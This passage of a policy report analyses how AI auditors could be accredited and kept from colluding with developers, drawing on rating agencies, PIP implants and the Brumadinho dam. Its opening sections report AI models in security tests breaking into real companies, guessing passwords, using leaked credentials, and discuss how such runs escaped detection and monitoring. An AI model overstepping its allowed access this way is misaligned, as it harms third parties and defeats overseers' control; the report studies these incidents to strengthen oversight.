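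Gemini's breaches happened in one of Irregular's tests, which required the model to retrieve information from a fictional company. The company shared its name with a real one, and the model accidentally had internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the breaches only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. The four developers' announcements about Irregular's tests were spread over seven weeks, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

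Both discoveries followed an unrelated breach, without which the cases might have stayed hidden much longer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its test records two days later, found its three incidents within another day and alerted Irregular, which had not known about the faulty setup. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that also followed the Hugging Face attack.

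None of these incidents involved a false certificate. Delays of three or four months barely weaken a penalty. At δ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives after 97 days keeps 97 percent of its force. The evidence on detection probability is more worrying, because neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Sampling the records would probably have failed too. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. An inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. Irregular adds that the problems usually began after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of suspicious activity because the models were supposed to be carrying out attacks.

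Live monitoring can catch problems faster. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data transfers during its evaluations of OpenAI models. OpenAI says the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

### Near misses

A regulator that cannot wait for serious failures could count near misses, events that might have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more common, so the evidence builds up faster. If there were ten for every serious failure, the fifteen-year wait in the first example would shrink to about eighteen months. This assumes that collusion also triples near misses, which it might not do if it hides rare dangers and leaves everyday safety unchanged.

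Near misses mainly measure how safe the developer is, and they count against Brook only if they contradict something it certified. If Brook had certified that Larkfield's tests were cut off from the internet, a single run that reached a real website would disprove the claim, even if it harmed no one. The more specific a certificate's claims are, the more a near miss can show about the auditor.

Developers and auditors can keep the number of recorded incidents low by not reporting them. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* says Google thought the breaches did not require public disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped once it recognised real companies. By that reasoning, many near misses would never reach a regulator. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* points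 out that Irregular's account did not give the total number of incidents.

Companies can also avoid finding near misses by not looking for them. Anthropic found three incidents partly because it searched 141,006 runs, and a company that searched none would have no incidents to report. A regulator should therefore ask how many runs each company searched and how, and penalise concealment more heavily than near misses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the inquiry in October that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches and was checking tests going back to November 2025.

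### Planted faults

When a regulator plants faults for Brook to find, as in the blind tests described earlier, it knows what Brook should find, and it can plant as many faults as it can afford. Suppose a careful auditor finds 80 percent of planted faults and a careless one finds half. If Brook finds 13 out of 16, that result is about 29 times as likely from a careful auditor as from a careless one. The regulator might be able to plant that many faults within a year or two.

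The results also help estimate what an audit missed. If Brook finds 15 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones, it has probably found about three-quarters of the real faults, which would leave about two undiscovered. This estimate works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. A regulator is likely to plant faults it already understands, but the real danger may be a fault nobody has thought of.

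Planted faults measure an auditor's skill and diligence. They also deter collusion if the auditor cannot tell which of the developer's alarming records are planted, because it then cannot safely suppress any of them. The regulator would have to plant the records without the knowledge of the developer's managers, or the developer could warn the auditor. Those managers would have good reason to object to hidden changes in their safety records.

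### Process, deferred pay and old records

Process measures are available at once and show whether Brook did what a good auditor would do, such as testing enough cases or checking its equipment. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before its tests began would have helped reveal the faulty setup sooner, and an inspector could have asked about that check on the first day. Aviation authorities could not measure the reliability of software, so they have relied on evidence of good practice, but Littlewood and Strigini consider such evidence insufficient.

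Auditors can game these process measures by inventing work or doing it half-heartedly, and honest work can also fall short. Irregular says it normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but its initial check missed the real website. Process measures are most useful when the steps they track are known to prevent failures, and AI auditing has had little time to establish which steps do.

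Deferred pay would let a regulator penalise an auditor that no longer exists. The regulator could hold back part of Brook's fee for ten years, perhaps in accounts for individual evaluators, and keep the money if a false certificate came to light. Deferring pay does not by itself show how well an auditor performs, and Brook would still discount money it received later. If the money earned 5 percent a year, Brook would need about $1.76m in the account to value it as highly as $1m today. Larkfield could also promise to replace whatever Brook forfeited. Everyone with money in the account, including the insiders most likely to know about old mistakes, would have a reason to keep quiet about them until it paid out. Insurance might cover some of the same losses, but it has its own incentive problems.

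Keeping records for a long time allows later checks that would otherwise be impossible, though it measures nothing by itself. Anthropic was able to find April's breaches in July because it had kept the transcripts. Better search tools may one day expose things in old records that nobody can find now, so an auditor who issued a false certificate could not be sure it would stay undetected just because it passed the first inspection.

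Companies could respond by recording less, deleting damaging files or hiding them among billions of harmless ones. A cryptographic fingerprint of the records, taken when an audit ends, would expose later changes but not anything left out from the start. The regulator would also need to penalise missing records even when it can't prove what was in them. Otherwise, deleting the records would be the easiest way to hide that a certificate was false.

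## How have officially recognised auditors failed in other industries?

Credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that lost much of their value in 2007 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, certified a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV SÜD, a separate German company, declared a Brazilian mining dam stable four months before it collapsed. In each case the company being assessed chose and paid the auditor, but the auditors failed in different ways.

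| | Rating agencies | TÜV Rheinland | TÜV SÜD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official standing | Recognised by the US securities regulator | Designated under EU medical-device law | Declarations accepted by Brazil's mining regulator |
| Chosen and paid by | Sellers of the securities | The implant maker, PIP | The mine's owner, Vale |
| What it vouched for | Low risk of default | PIP's procedures for making implants | The dam's stability when it signed |
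| Warning sign | Banks took business to more lenient agencies | PIP bought too little approved gel for the implants it made | A safety factor of 1.09, against a usual minimum of 1.3 |
| Time until exposure | A year or more | Most of a decade | Seven months from the first declaration |
| Main sanction | Settlements of $1.375bn and $864m | Civil damages | A fine of about €3,000 and a court order to stop dam work |

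### Commercial pressure on the rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate them. The US securities regulator had recognised the main agencies, including Moody's, since 1975. Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds relied on their ratings, so buyers often needed a high rating as much as sellers did. The official commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, its safest grade, in 2006.

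Scholl writes that if someone at a rating agency thought a package did not deserve triple-A, the bank would take it to a more compliant competitor. This pressure required no bribe, and it fits the statistical evidence that ratings rose with the fees an agency could expect. It does not establish that analysts knew any particular rating was false.

The rating agencies argued that ratings were opinions about the future, and that most economists and regulators had also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. This argument has some merit, since an honest agency with a poor model of the housing market would have issued many of the same ratings. But when S&P settled with the US government and a group of states in 2015, it acknowledged that concern for its relationships with issuers had affected its decisions about updating its rating models. It did not admit breaking the law. Moody's settled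 similar claims two years later, and both agencies kept their official recognition.

### A manufacturer that deceived its auditor

The Star's *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021) reports that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its breast implants with cheap industrial-grade silicone. Under EU law, a manufacturer could choose among certifiers that member states had designated, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. The certifier examined PIP's manufacturing procedures but did not have to test finished implants. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial gel.

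The scandal broke in 2010, after many implants had ruptured. A court convicted the manufacturer, PIP, of fraud, but the company had gone bankrupt and could not pay damages, so the women sought them from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, according to Courthouse News. No court has found that TÜV Rheinland colluded with PIP. The lawsuits are about how thoroughly an honest certifier should have checked.

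In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *German implant tester faces retrial*, TÜV Rheinland says it worked diligently and complied fully with the regulations. The EU's highest court gave this some support in 2017, when it ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though they did have to investigate if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules.

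PIP's accounts contained such evidence. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. An auditor could have found this without opening an implant. For an AI auditor, the equivalent would be to compare the computing power Larkfield paid for with the training runs it declared.

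French courts took years to settle on this view. The first court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about $6.5m to some 1,700 women, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, sent the case back for retrial. In 2021, the court in Aix awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. A Paris appeal court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent that year, in a case brought by 2,700 women.

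The Cour de cassation ruled on the question again in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the court held that the certifier could be liable insofar as it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by particular facts, that could have exposed the defect.

The total compensation TÜV Rheinland owes could still grow. The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the court in Aix awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 in 2023, and that their lawyers expected other victims to use the decision as a benchmark. If 13,000 women each received that average, the company would owe about €215m.

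If someone other than PIP had chosen and paid the certifier, the certifier might have looked harder. But that would not have changed what the certificate covered or stopped PIP from hiding the gel before an announced visit.

### The dam at Brumadinho

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, kept wet waste from an iron mine behind a dam near the town of Brumadinho. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Twice a year, Vale had to send the National Mining Agency a declaration, signed by an outside auditor, that the dam was stable. Without a signed declaration, Vale would have had to stop operating the dam. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary signed declarations in June and September 2018.

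Much of the dispute is about the dam's safety factor, which is the strength that holds a dam up divided by the forces that could bring it down. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. The waste at Brumadinho could also liquefy. If the load on wet ground changes faster than water can drain away, water pressure can force the grains apart, and the ground then flows like a thick liquid. The subsidiary calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for these undrained conditions and passed the dam against its own minimum of 1.05. The usual minimum in Brazil and abroad was 1.3, according to CGU's *Relatório Final*, from an investigation by Brazil's federal comptroller under the country's anti-corruption law.

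CGU concedes that the Brazilian standard left this minimum to the auditor, so the low figure did not prove fraud by itself. But the investigators concluded that the auditor already knew the minimum was inadequate, rather than relying on one that only later turned out to be. A geologist testified that the academic article the auditor had cited for its minimum did not set one. An engineer from another firm, Potamos, testified that the TÜV SÜD engineer who signed the declarations had told him the minimum had to come down to 1.05 or the dam would not pass. TÜV SÜD disputes this account.

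Internal emails suggest that the pressure came from Vale. In one, according to CGU, TÜV SÜD staff called Vale's willingness to use another of the firm's contracts "blackmail". In another, an employee described audit shopping, asking whether Vale would bring in a new company every time the dam failed to pass, until it got the result it wanted. Vale had already replaced an earlier auditor, Tractebel.

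TÜV SÜD denies fraud. It says that the declarations complied with Brazilian law, that it earned only ordinary fees, and that companies often change auditors. It made 17 safety recommendations and says Vale did not follow many of them. In its appeal, summarised in CGU's *Nota Técnica nº 2449/2024* (2024), the subsidiary argues that if it had wanted to cheat, it could have reused earlier auditors' assumptions and reported a safety factor above 1.3.

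That last argument is hard to dismiss, because the subsidiary did report a worse figure than it had to. But even if its engineers calculated honestly, the firm could have lowered the pass mark when it saw the result. CGU also replies that an auditor with 17 recommendations outstanding should have withheld the declaration, because a client that already has its certificate can easily ignore advice.

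This is the only one of the three cases in which an official body has found that an auditor knowingly helped its client deceive a regulator. However, CGU says that much of its evidence is circumstantial, and the anti-corruption law makes companies liable without proof of intent. CGU also declined to decide whether the declarations had anything to do with the collapse.

The mining agency used the declarations, among other information, to decide which dams to inspect first. A false declaration therefore moved a dam down the list and made the falsehood less likely to be discovered, reducing q in the honesty condition. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it sent its back-checkers mainly to developers with poor audit results. This is another reason to choose some checks at random.

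Vale and the subsidiary also failed to tell the agency about an accident during the installation of deep drains in the dam on 11 June 2018, two days before the first declaration. TÜV SÜD says that Vale dealt with the accident within three days and that it did no lasting damage, but the agency thought it deserved the highest severity score. Public inspectors may not have done much better with what they knew. TÜV SÜD points out that Brazilian authorities inspected the dam two months before the collapse and raised no safety concerns.

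### Penalties and trials after Brumadinho

In November 2023, CGU fined the subsidiary R$18,210.51 (roughly €3,000) and ordered it to publicise the decision. The subsidiary asked CGU to reconsider, which suspended both penalties during the review. Vale's fine for the same matter was about $17m, according to SteelOrbis' *Vale fined $17 million for misleading information about Brumadinho dam* (2022).

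Mercado&Consumo reports that the auditor's fine was so small because CGU based it on the turnover of the Brazilian subsidiary, not the German parent. CGU's investigators had also wanted to hold a German affiliate responsible, but CGU's lawyers found too little evidence that the affiliate had taken part. A large auditing group can therefore face a very small fine if a small subsidiary signs the certificate.

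Losing its dam inspection business probably cost TÜV SÜD more than the fine. A Brazilian judge suspended the company's work on dam safety, according to Por Dentro de Minas, and Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021) reported that it had stopped offering dam inspections.

The largest financial threat to TÜV Süd is a civil case in Munich. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) reports that 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are seeking more than €600m. The court began hearing engineers on 2 December 2026 and is not expected to rule before 2027. It is examining what a German engineer knew about the dam and whether he could have judged its stability. A Brazilian engineer testified that the two of them had not discussed technical questions, according to Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote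 bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. The claimants' lawyers say that Brazilian staff had doubts and showed the German engineer a presentation before the firm decided to certify the dam.

The criminal cases are also unresolved. A Brazilian court will hear survivors, witnesses and defendants until May 2027, after which a judge may send the case to a jury, according to Agência Brasil (2026). The defendants include eleven former Vale directors, managers and engineers and four TÜV SÜD employees. Prosecutors in Munich have been investigating since October 2019 and expected to finish by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

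The collapse exposed the problem within months, but the legal penalties have taken years, which weakens them as a deterrent. PIP's victims were still winning new compensation awards 13 years after the scandal broke.

### Arthur Andersen and FTX's auditor

Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen said that Enron had withheld information from its auditors and that the destruction followed the firm's normal policy on old documents. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

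FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. Its auditor, Prager Metis, paid $745,000 to settle the US securities regulator's claims about the FTX audits, without admitting them. Scholl cites this as an example of an insubstantial fine. If an auditor faced no other penalty and half of false certificates were discovered, it would issue a false certificate for any benefit above about $370,000.

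Andersen's criminal fine was smaller still, at $500,000. The firm collapsed because its clients left and its conviction barred it from auditing public companies. In the honesty condition, this is the loss of the accreditation rent, which for a firm of Andersen's size was worth thousands of times the fine. The penalty was also irreversible, so the Supreme Court's decision came too late to save the firm.

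An AI auditor's clients might not leave it as Andersen's did. Companies left Andersen partly because investors no longer trusted accounts with its signature. But if the law requires only a certificate from an accredited auditor, a developer has no reason to drop an auditor known for leniency, and might even prefer it. Scholl suspects that some buyers of AI systems would also prefer minimal compliance, as a sign that the developer was concentrating on features. The regulator would then have to withdraw the auditor's accreditation, which governments are reluctant to do to a large auditor.

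### Why airliner certification has a better record

Regulators have had much more success with airliners. No US passenger airliner crashed with heavy loss of life between February 2009 and January 2025. Much of this is due to better engines, pilot training and air traffic control, but most people who study safety also consider the system of certification and investigation a success.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes in the United States. In civil aircraft certification, public officials are closely involved in designing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and officials judge only the auditors. The paper found that public bodies generally did more of the work where verification was costly, information was sensitive, and the risks were uncertain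 or could seriously harm third parties.

Failures in aviation are also very likely to be detected. A manufacturer cannot hide a crash, and an agency with no role in certifying aircraft investigates it, usually with flight recorder data, and publishes the cause. Airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft every day, so a fault shared by those aircraft tends to appear soon, and the regulator can ground every copy.

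The system still failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Even a regime with an excellent record can fail when it delegates work to a client that deceives it. But investigators connected the crashes to the software within months, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. If someone built a biological weapon with the help of Larkfield's model, investigators might never learn that the model had contributed.

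### What these cases can and cannot show

The failures at PIP and Brumadinho show how a certificate can become false. Courts and investigators had purchase records, emails and sworn testimony that a statistical study would rarely include. This evidence shows, for example, that an auditor can overlook a simple mismatch in a client's accounts, and that a client can threaten to withhold other work.

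These cases are well known only because they ended badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often auditors fail. Suppose clients pay 900 of 1,000 auditors, a public fund pays the other 100, and 1 percent of each group fail. Nine of the ten failures would then involve an auditor paid by its client, even though the method of payment made no difference. Estimating the effect of payment requires a comparison that includes successful audits, like the experiment in Gujarat. The aviation example also does not prove that public involvement makes audits work. Stein and colleagues say that their case studies do not directly measure how effective each regime is or establish causes.

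Warning signs are also easier to recognise after a failure. A safety factor of 1.09 looks damning now that the dam has collapsed. Judging how much it should have alarmed an inspector in 2018 also requires the safety factors of similar dams that are still standing.

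## Which accreditation designs make collusion harder?

Designing an accreditation system involves about ten choices that affect whether Brook would collude with Larkfield. Under the honesty condition, Brook refuses a benefit B as long as B ≤ q × (F + δR/(1 − δ)). A design can reduce the benefit (B) or raise the detection probability (q), the fine (F) or the yearly accreditation rent (R). The formula applies only if the regulator imposes a penalty after discovering a false certificate, so a design can also make the regulator more willing to do that.

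| Design | Effect on the honesty condition | Main cost | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Raises R by limiting competition | Fewer auditors | Reopen a banned firm under a new name |
| Accreditation for named kinds of work | Makes a partial loss of R possible, so a penalty is more likely | Very few auditors in each field | Use an accredited firm as a front |
| Fewer auditors | Raises R, but makes revocation less likely | Nobody to take over | Become indispensable |
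| Assignment by a third party | Lowers B by removing the reward of repeat business | A worse match of skills | Influence whoever assigns |
| Pooled fund | Lowers B and can protect R | Compulsory fees and delay | Reward the auditor outside the fund |
| Rotation | Lowers B and raises q | Lost expertise | Auditors overlook one another's mistakes |
| Ban on consulting and equity | Lowers B | Fewer eligible experts | Use a sister company or indirect holdings |
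| Cooling-off period | Lowers B for individuals | Puts off recruits | Promise a job for later |
| Auditor liability | Raises F and perhaps q | Drives out small auditors | Sign through a subsidiary with few assets |
| Graded sanctions | Makes some penalty more likely | Smaller penalties | Bargain for the mildest one |

Nobody has yet tested these designs on auditors of frontier AI. The case for each rests on evidence from other industries and on reasoning about incentives, and some of the designs work against one another.

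### Entry tests and specialties

An entry test can keep out auditors who do not know how to test a model, but it is much worse at keeping out dishonest ones, who can pass an exam as easily as anyone else. It affects collusion mainly through the rent a firm would lose if its accreditation were revoked. If a firm could become accredited in a week, Brook's owners could respond to a revocation by opening a new firm and would lose almost nothing. The test therefore has to be slow or expensive to repeat, and the regulator has to check who owns and manages each applicant.

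Raji and colleagues found little evidence that strict licensing improves quality. Several studies of accountants found no meaningful effect, and stricter licensing of dentists did not improve their patients' teeth. Training has better support, since it made food safety inspectors more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to a government licence, partly because licensing tends to reduce supply and demand for AI audits is likely to grow quickly. But restricting supply also creates accreditation rent, so a scheme that admits every competent auditor may leave each of them with little to lose by colluding.

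Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered programme that would start with a basic credential covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Evaluators could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or information security. An organisation's accreditation could depend on its credentialed staff and its quality management. People without credentials could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help train newcomers. Kalkar and colleagues would also accredit organisations only for defined kinds of work.

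Accrediting auditors by specialty lets the regulator impose a smaller penalty than closing a firm. If biosecurity work brought in a third of Brook's $2m rent, permanently losing its biosecurity accreditation would cost it $6m in future rent, compared with $18m for losing all its accreditations. A regulator that would hesitate to impose the larger penalty might well impose the smaller one. However, a country with five accredited auditors might have only one that can test for biological misuse, so even the smaller penalty could leave nobody to do that testing.

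Specialties also encourage subcontracting. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an eligible lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

It is also unclear who should run such a programme. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, the wider field that includes auditing. The interviewees generally supported accreditation and certification but disagreed about who should provide them, and some doubted that certification would make practice consistent enough to be effective.

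### How many auditors should there be?

When there are fewer auditors, each earns a larger rent, as in Strausz's model, but the threat of revocation is weaker. The next table combines the two effects, assuming that accredited auditors share a total rent of $6m a year equally, that half of false certificates are discovered, and that the fine is $5m. The chances of revocation are guesses.

| Auditors | Yearly rent each | Chance of revocation after discovery | Largest benefit each would refuse |
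|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6m | 10% | $5.2m |
| 2 | $3m | 50% | $9.3m |
| 3 | $2m | 90% | $10.6m |
| 6 | $1m | 100% | $7m |
| 10 | $0.6m | 100% | $5.2m |

Under these guesses, each auditor in a group of three would resist a larger bribe than a single auditor would, or than each auditor in a group of ten would. A single auditor would do better than three only if the regulator were willing to revoke its accreditation after more than 30 percent of discoveries. Different guesses would change the best number. The calculation also overrates large groups because it ignores price competition and the cost of maintaining several expert teams.

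Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly so that one failure does not stop all audits. Raji and colleagues would extend accreditation beyond academic researchers to public interest groups, law firms and journalists. Both proposals would make replacement auditors easier to find, but a larger pool would leave less rent for each auditor unless the total rent grew with it.

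A regulator with few auditors can make revocation more credible by preparing for it. Otherwise, an auditor such as Brook could reasonably expect the regulator to back down. The regulator could pay another firm to stay ready, or keep enough public inspectors to take over for several months. If only Brook's managers had colluded, its evaluators could take their expertise to another accredited firm. The regulator would also need a rule for the certificates Brook had already issued. Cancelling them all at once would punish developers that had done nothing wrong, so the regulator might leave most in force briefly while another auditor rechecked them.

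### Assignment and pooled funds

If Larkfield neither chooses nor pays its auditor, it cannot reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again the next year. A pooled fund can also set fees high enough for honest auditors to make a profit, so price competition does not eliminate the accreditation rent.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a voluntary version in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at $10m to $50m. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would administer the fund and use it to select and pay the assessors. The weakness is that a company could stop contributing if it disliked an assessor's findings.

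Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and require it in advance. They illustrate the limits of voluntary funding with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Meta put $130m into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for more money when that runs out.

The precedents for a compulsory fund support only parts of the idea. US public companies pay fees to support the PCAOB, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards reviews by public officials, not private auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, though it can also let the firm make the appointment. Gujarat's experiment combined random assignment with central payment, but it also included back-checks. Brundage and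 colleagues considered the evidence too limited to recommend any one payment model, though they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Choosing an auditor for each release could also take too long. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release models about two months apart. If bidding, selection and objections took six weeks, most of the time between releases would pass before the auditor ran a test. A fund could avoid the delay by assigning an auditor such as Brook to cover every Larkfield release for two years. But Larkfield and Brook would then have two years to build the kind of relationship that Tirole expected to sustain hidden bargains.

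### Rotation

Rotation limits such relationships by replacing the auditor after a fixed period. It can also raise the detection probability, because the new auditor may find what the old one concealed. In the earlier example with a detection probability of about 0.16, Brook refused benefits of up to about $3.8m. If, a year later, a new auditor took over and had a 30 percent chance of exposing a false certificate that everyone else had missed, Brook would refuse up to about $9m.

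Real audits offer some support for this. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. They also cite a study of financial auditing, which found that rotating the lead partner brought few benefits overall, although companies corrected more of their published accounts in the two years after a change. These corrections suggest that new partners noticed errors their predecessors had missed.

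Rotating auditors means losing expertise. An auditor may need months to learn how Larkfield trains its models, where it keeps its logs and which employees know about past problems. An inexperienced replacement is also easier to deceive. A regulator could reduce the loss by replacing the lead evaluator but keeping some technical staff for another audit, though those staff might also keep the friendships that rotation was meant to break.

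With only three auditors, rotation can create a new form of collusion. If two auditors each expect to take over one of the other's clients, each may overlook the other's mistakes in the hope of similar treatment. The regulator would still need to do its own back-checks, and it could penalise a new auditor for ignoring clear signs that an earlier certificate was false. Rotation also does little if the developer chooses each replacement, because every change gives it another chance to shop for a lenient auditor.

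### Consulting, shares and future jobs

Kalkar and colleagues would prohibit auditors from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. The evidence mostly supports this ban. Raji and colleagues describe one study that found lower-quality financial audits where clients were willing to buy other services later, and another that found the prospect of such sales did not reduce the quality of independent reports for companies facing a takeover. A ban could also cover sister companies, since Larkfield might otherwise send the consulting work to another firm with the same owners.

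A related rule limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same fees would need at least ten clients to meet a 10 percent limit and seven to meet a 15 percent limit. Few auditors could meet either limit with frontier AI clients alone, so the rule would favour large firms with other business. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

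Owning shares in a developer can influence an evaluator even if the two have made no deal. If a failed audit would reduce Larkfield's value by 5 percent, an evaluator with $3m of its shares would lose $150,000 by reporting honestly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the audited company but let others on the team hold disclosed shares. They worry that a complete ban would exclude too many experts, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell quickly. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule excluding any evaluator who holds shares directly or has an immediate family member who does. The stricter rule seems right for anyone who can alter a test result, whatever their title.

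Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between auditors and developers, work best on impatient people. An evaluator who values money due next year at 70 cents on the dollar would value a job that started two years late at about half as much as one that started on time. But a long waiting period could keep good candidates out of auditing. Brundage and colleagues report that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation, and they suggest that recent employees of developers could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

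### Should auditors pay for their mistakes?

If victims could sue Brook over a false certificate, it would have more to lose, and their lawyers might uncover evidence that the regulator missed. Under strict liability, they could recover damages even if Brook had been careful. Some legal scholars have proposed a modified form of strict liability for financial gatekeepers, such as auditors and rating agencies, whose approval a company needs to raise money. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) argues against extending that proposal to AI.

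One reason is that AI law lacks settled standards. Experts still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, whereas financial auditors work with much better-defined concepts. Court decisions would therefore be unpredictable, making lawsuits and insurance expensive. Auditors might protect themselves by demanding more precautions than the law required. Langenbucher also expects the public to read too much into certificates. If Brook checked only for biological misuse, people might still believe it had examined the whole system. Strict liability would then penalise a firm that had seen only part of the system and was not in the best position to prevent the harm.

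Honest auditors would also bear much of the cost. If careful audits still missed a danger one time in twenty, and victims recovered $50m each time, strict liability would cost Brook an average of $2.5m per audit, more than its yearly rent. Brook would have to raise its fees or leave the market, and small firms would probably leave first. With fewer auditors left, the threat of revocation would become less credible. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, might refuse to assess the most dangerous systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, provided that it does not create cases where neither auditor nor developer is liable.

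Langenbucher's argument is persuasive for honest mistakes but much weaker for fabricated results, because a court can decide whether Brook ran a test it claimed to have run without an agreed definition of fairness.

Negligence is harder to judge because an auditor is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts may disagree about what that involves. In the PIP breast implant case, Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations and could rely on the manufacturer's documents, but French courts found the company negligent for the same conduct. The German court later held that victims could sue certifiers in some circumstances.

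Langenbucher proposes rules that apply before any harm occurs, instead of strict liability. Auditors would need accreditation under independence rules modelled on the EU's rules for product certifiers. The EU rules prohibit consulting that might affect a certifier's judgement and require independence from both the developer and its competitors.

She would also publish auditors' general methods but give each developer only a short certificate or score. Outsiders could then spot weak methods without learning developers' secrets. She acknowledges that publication could reduce an auditor's competitive advantage and lock in immature methods. It could also help Larkfield prepare for the tests, so auditors would have to keep their exact prompts secret.

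A board committee or a specialist team within the developer would deal with the auditor. If a Larkfield manager pressured Brook, Brook could complain to people who did not report to that manager, though this would help only if those people wanted to hear bad news.

Langenbucher also observes that new auditors have no reputation to lose, so leniency may be a sensible way to win clients. Established firms have reputations to lose but are more likely to have consulting business with the companies they audit. A regulator could require new auditors to deposit money that they would forfeit if they issued a false certificate. The deposit would have to be large enough to deter false certificates but small enough for a new firm to afford.

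### Graded sanctions

Regulators are more likely to use a penalty that does not destroy the auditor. At δ = 0.9, a three-year suspension would cost Brook about $4.9m in lost rent. Suspending Brook after every discovery would deter it slightly more than permanently revoking its accreditation after only one discovery in four, which would cost it $4.5m on average.

The graded quality reviews that Kalkar and colleagues propose would also affect future assignments, so a fund could give a weak auditor less work before the regulator took formal action. However, this would allow favouritism unless the fund publishes its reasons.

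Graded sanctions deter poorly if the regulator always chooses the mildest. Brook might treat a small fine as a business expense, or describe a bribe as a record-keeping error and promise to improve. The regulator can reserve the mildest sanctions for honest mistakes and announce a severe minimum for fabricated evidence. It should also treat some offences as serious even if nobody can prove that a certificate was false. For example, according to Raji and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw accreditation from a food safety auditor that refuses to show the agency records.

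### One regulator or several bodies?

Raji and colleagues (2022) favour an audit oversight board, either within a public agency or as a separate public interest institution. Their proposal covers AI in general, including hiring software and online advertising. The board would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could also require auditor rotation, discipline auditors and forbid them to sell other services to their clients. Raji and colleagues also see benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. A board with all these powers could connect a poor audit with a suspicious assignment or a conflict of interest, but anyone who captured it would influence the whole system.

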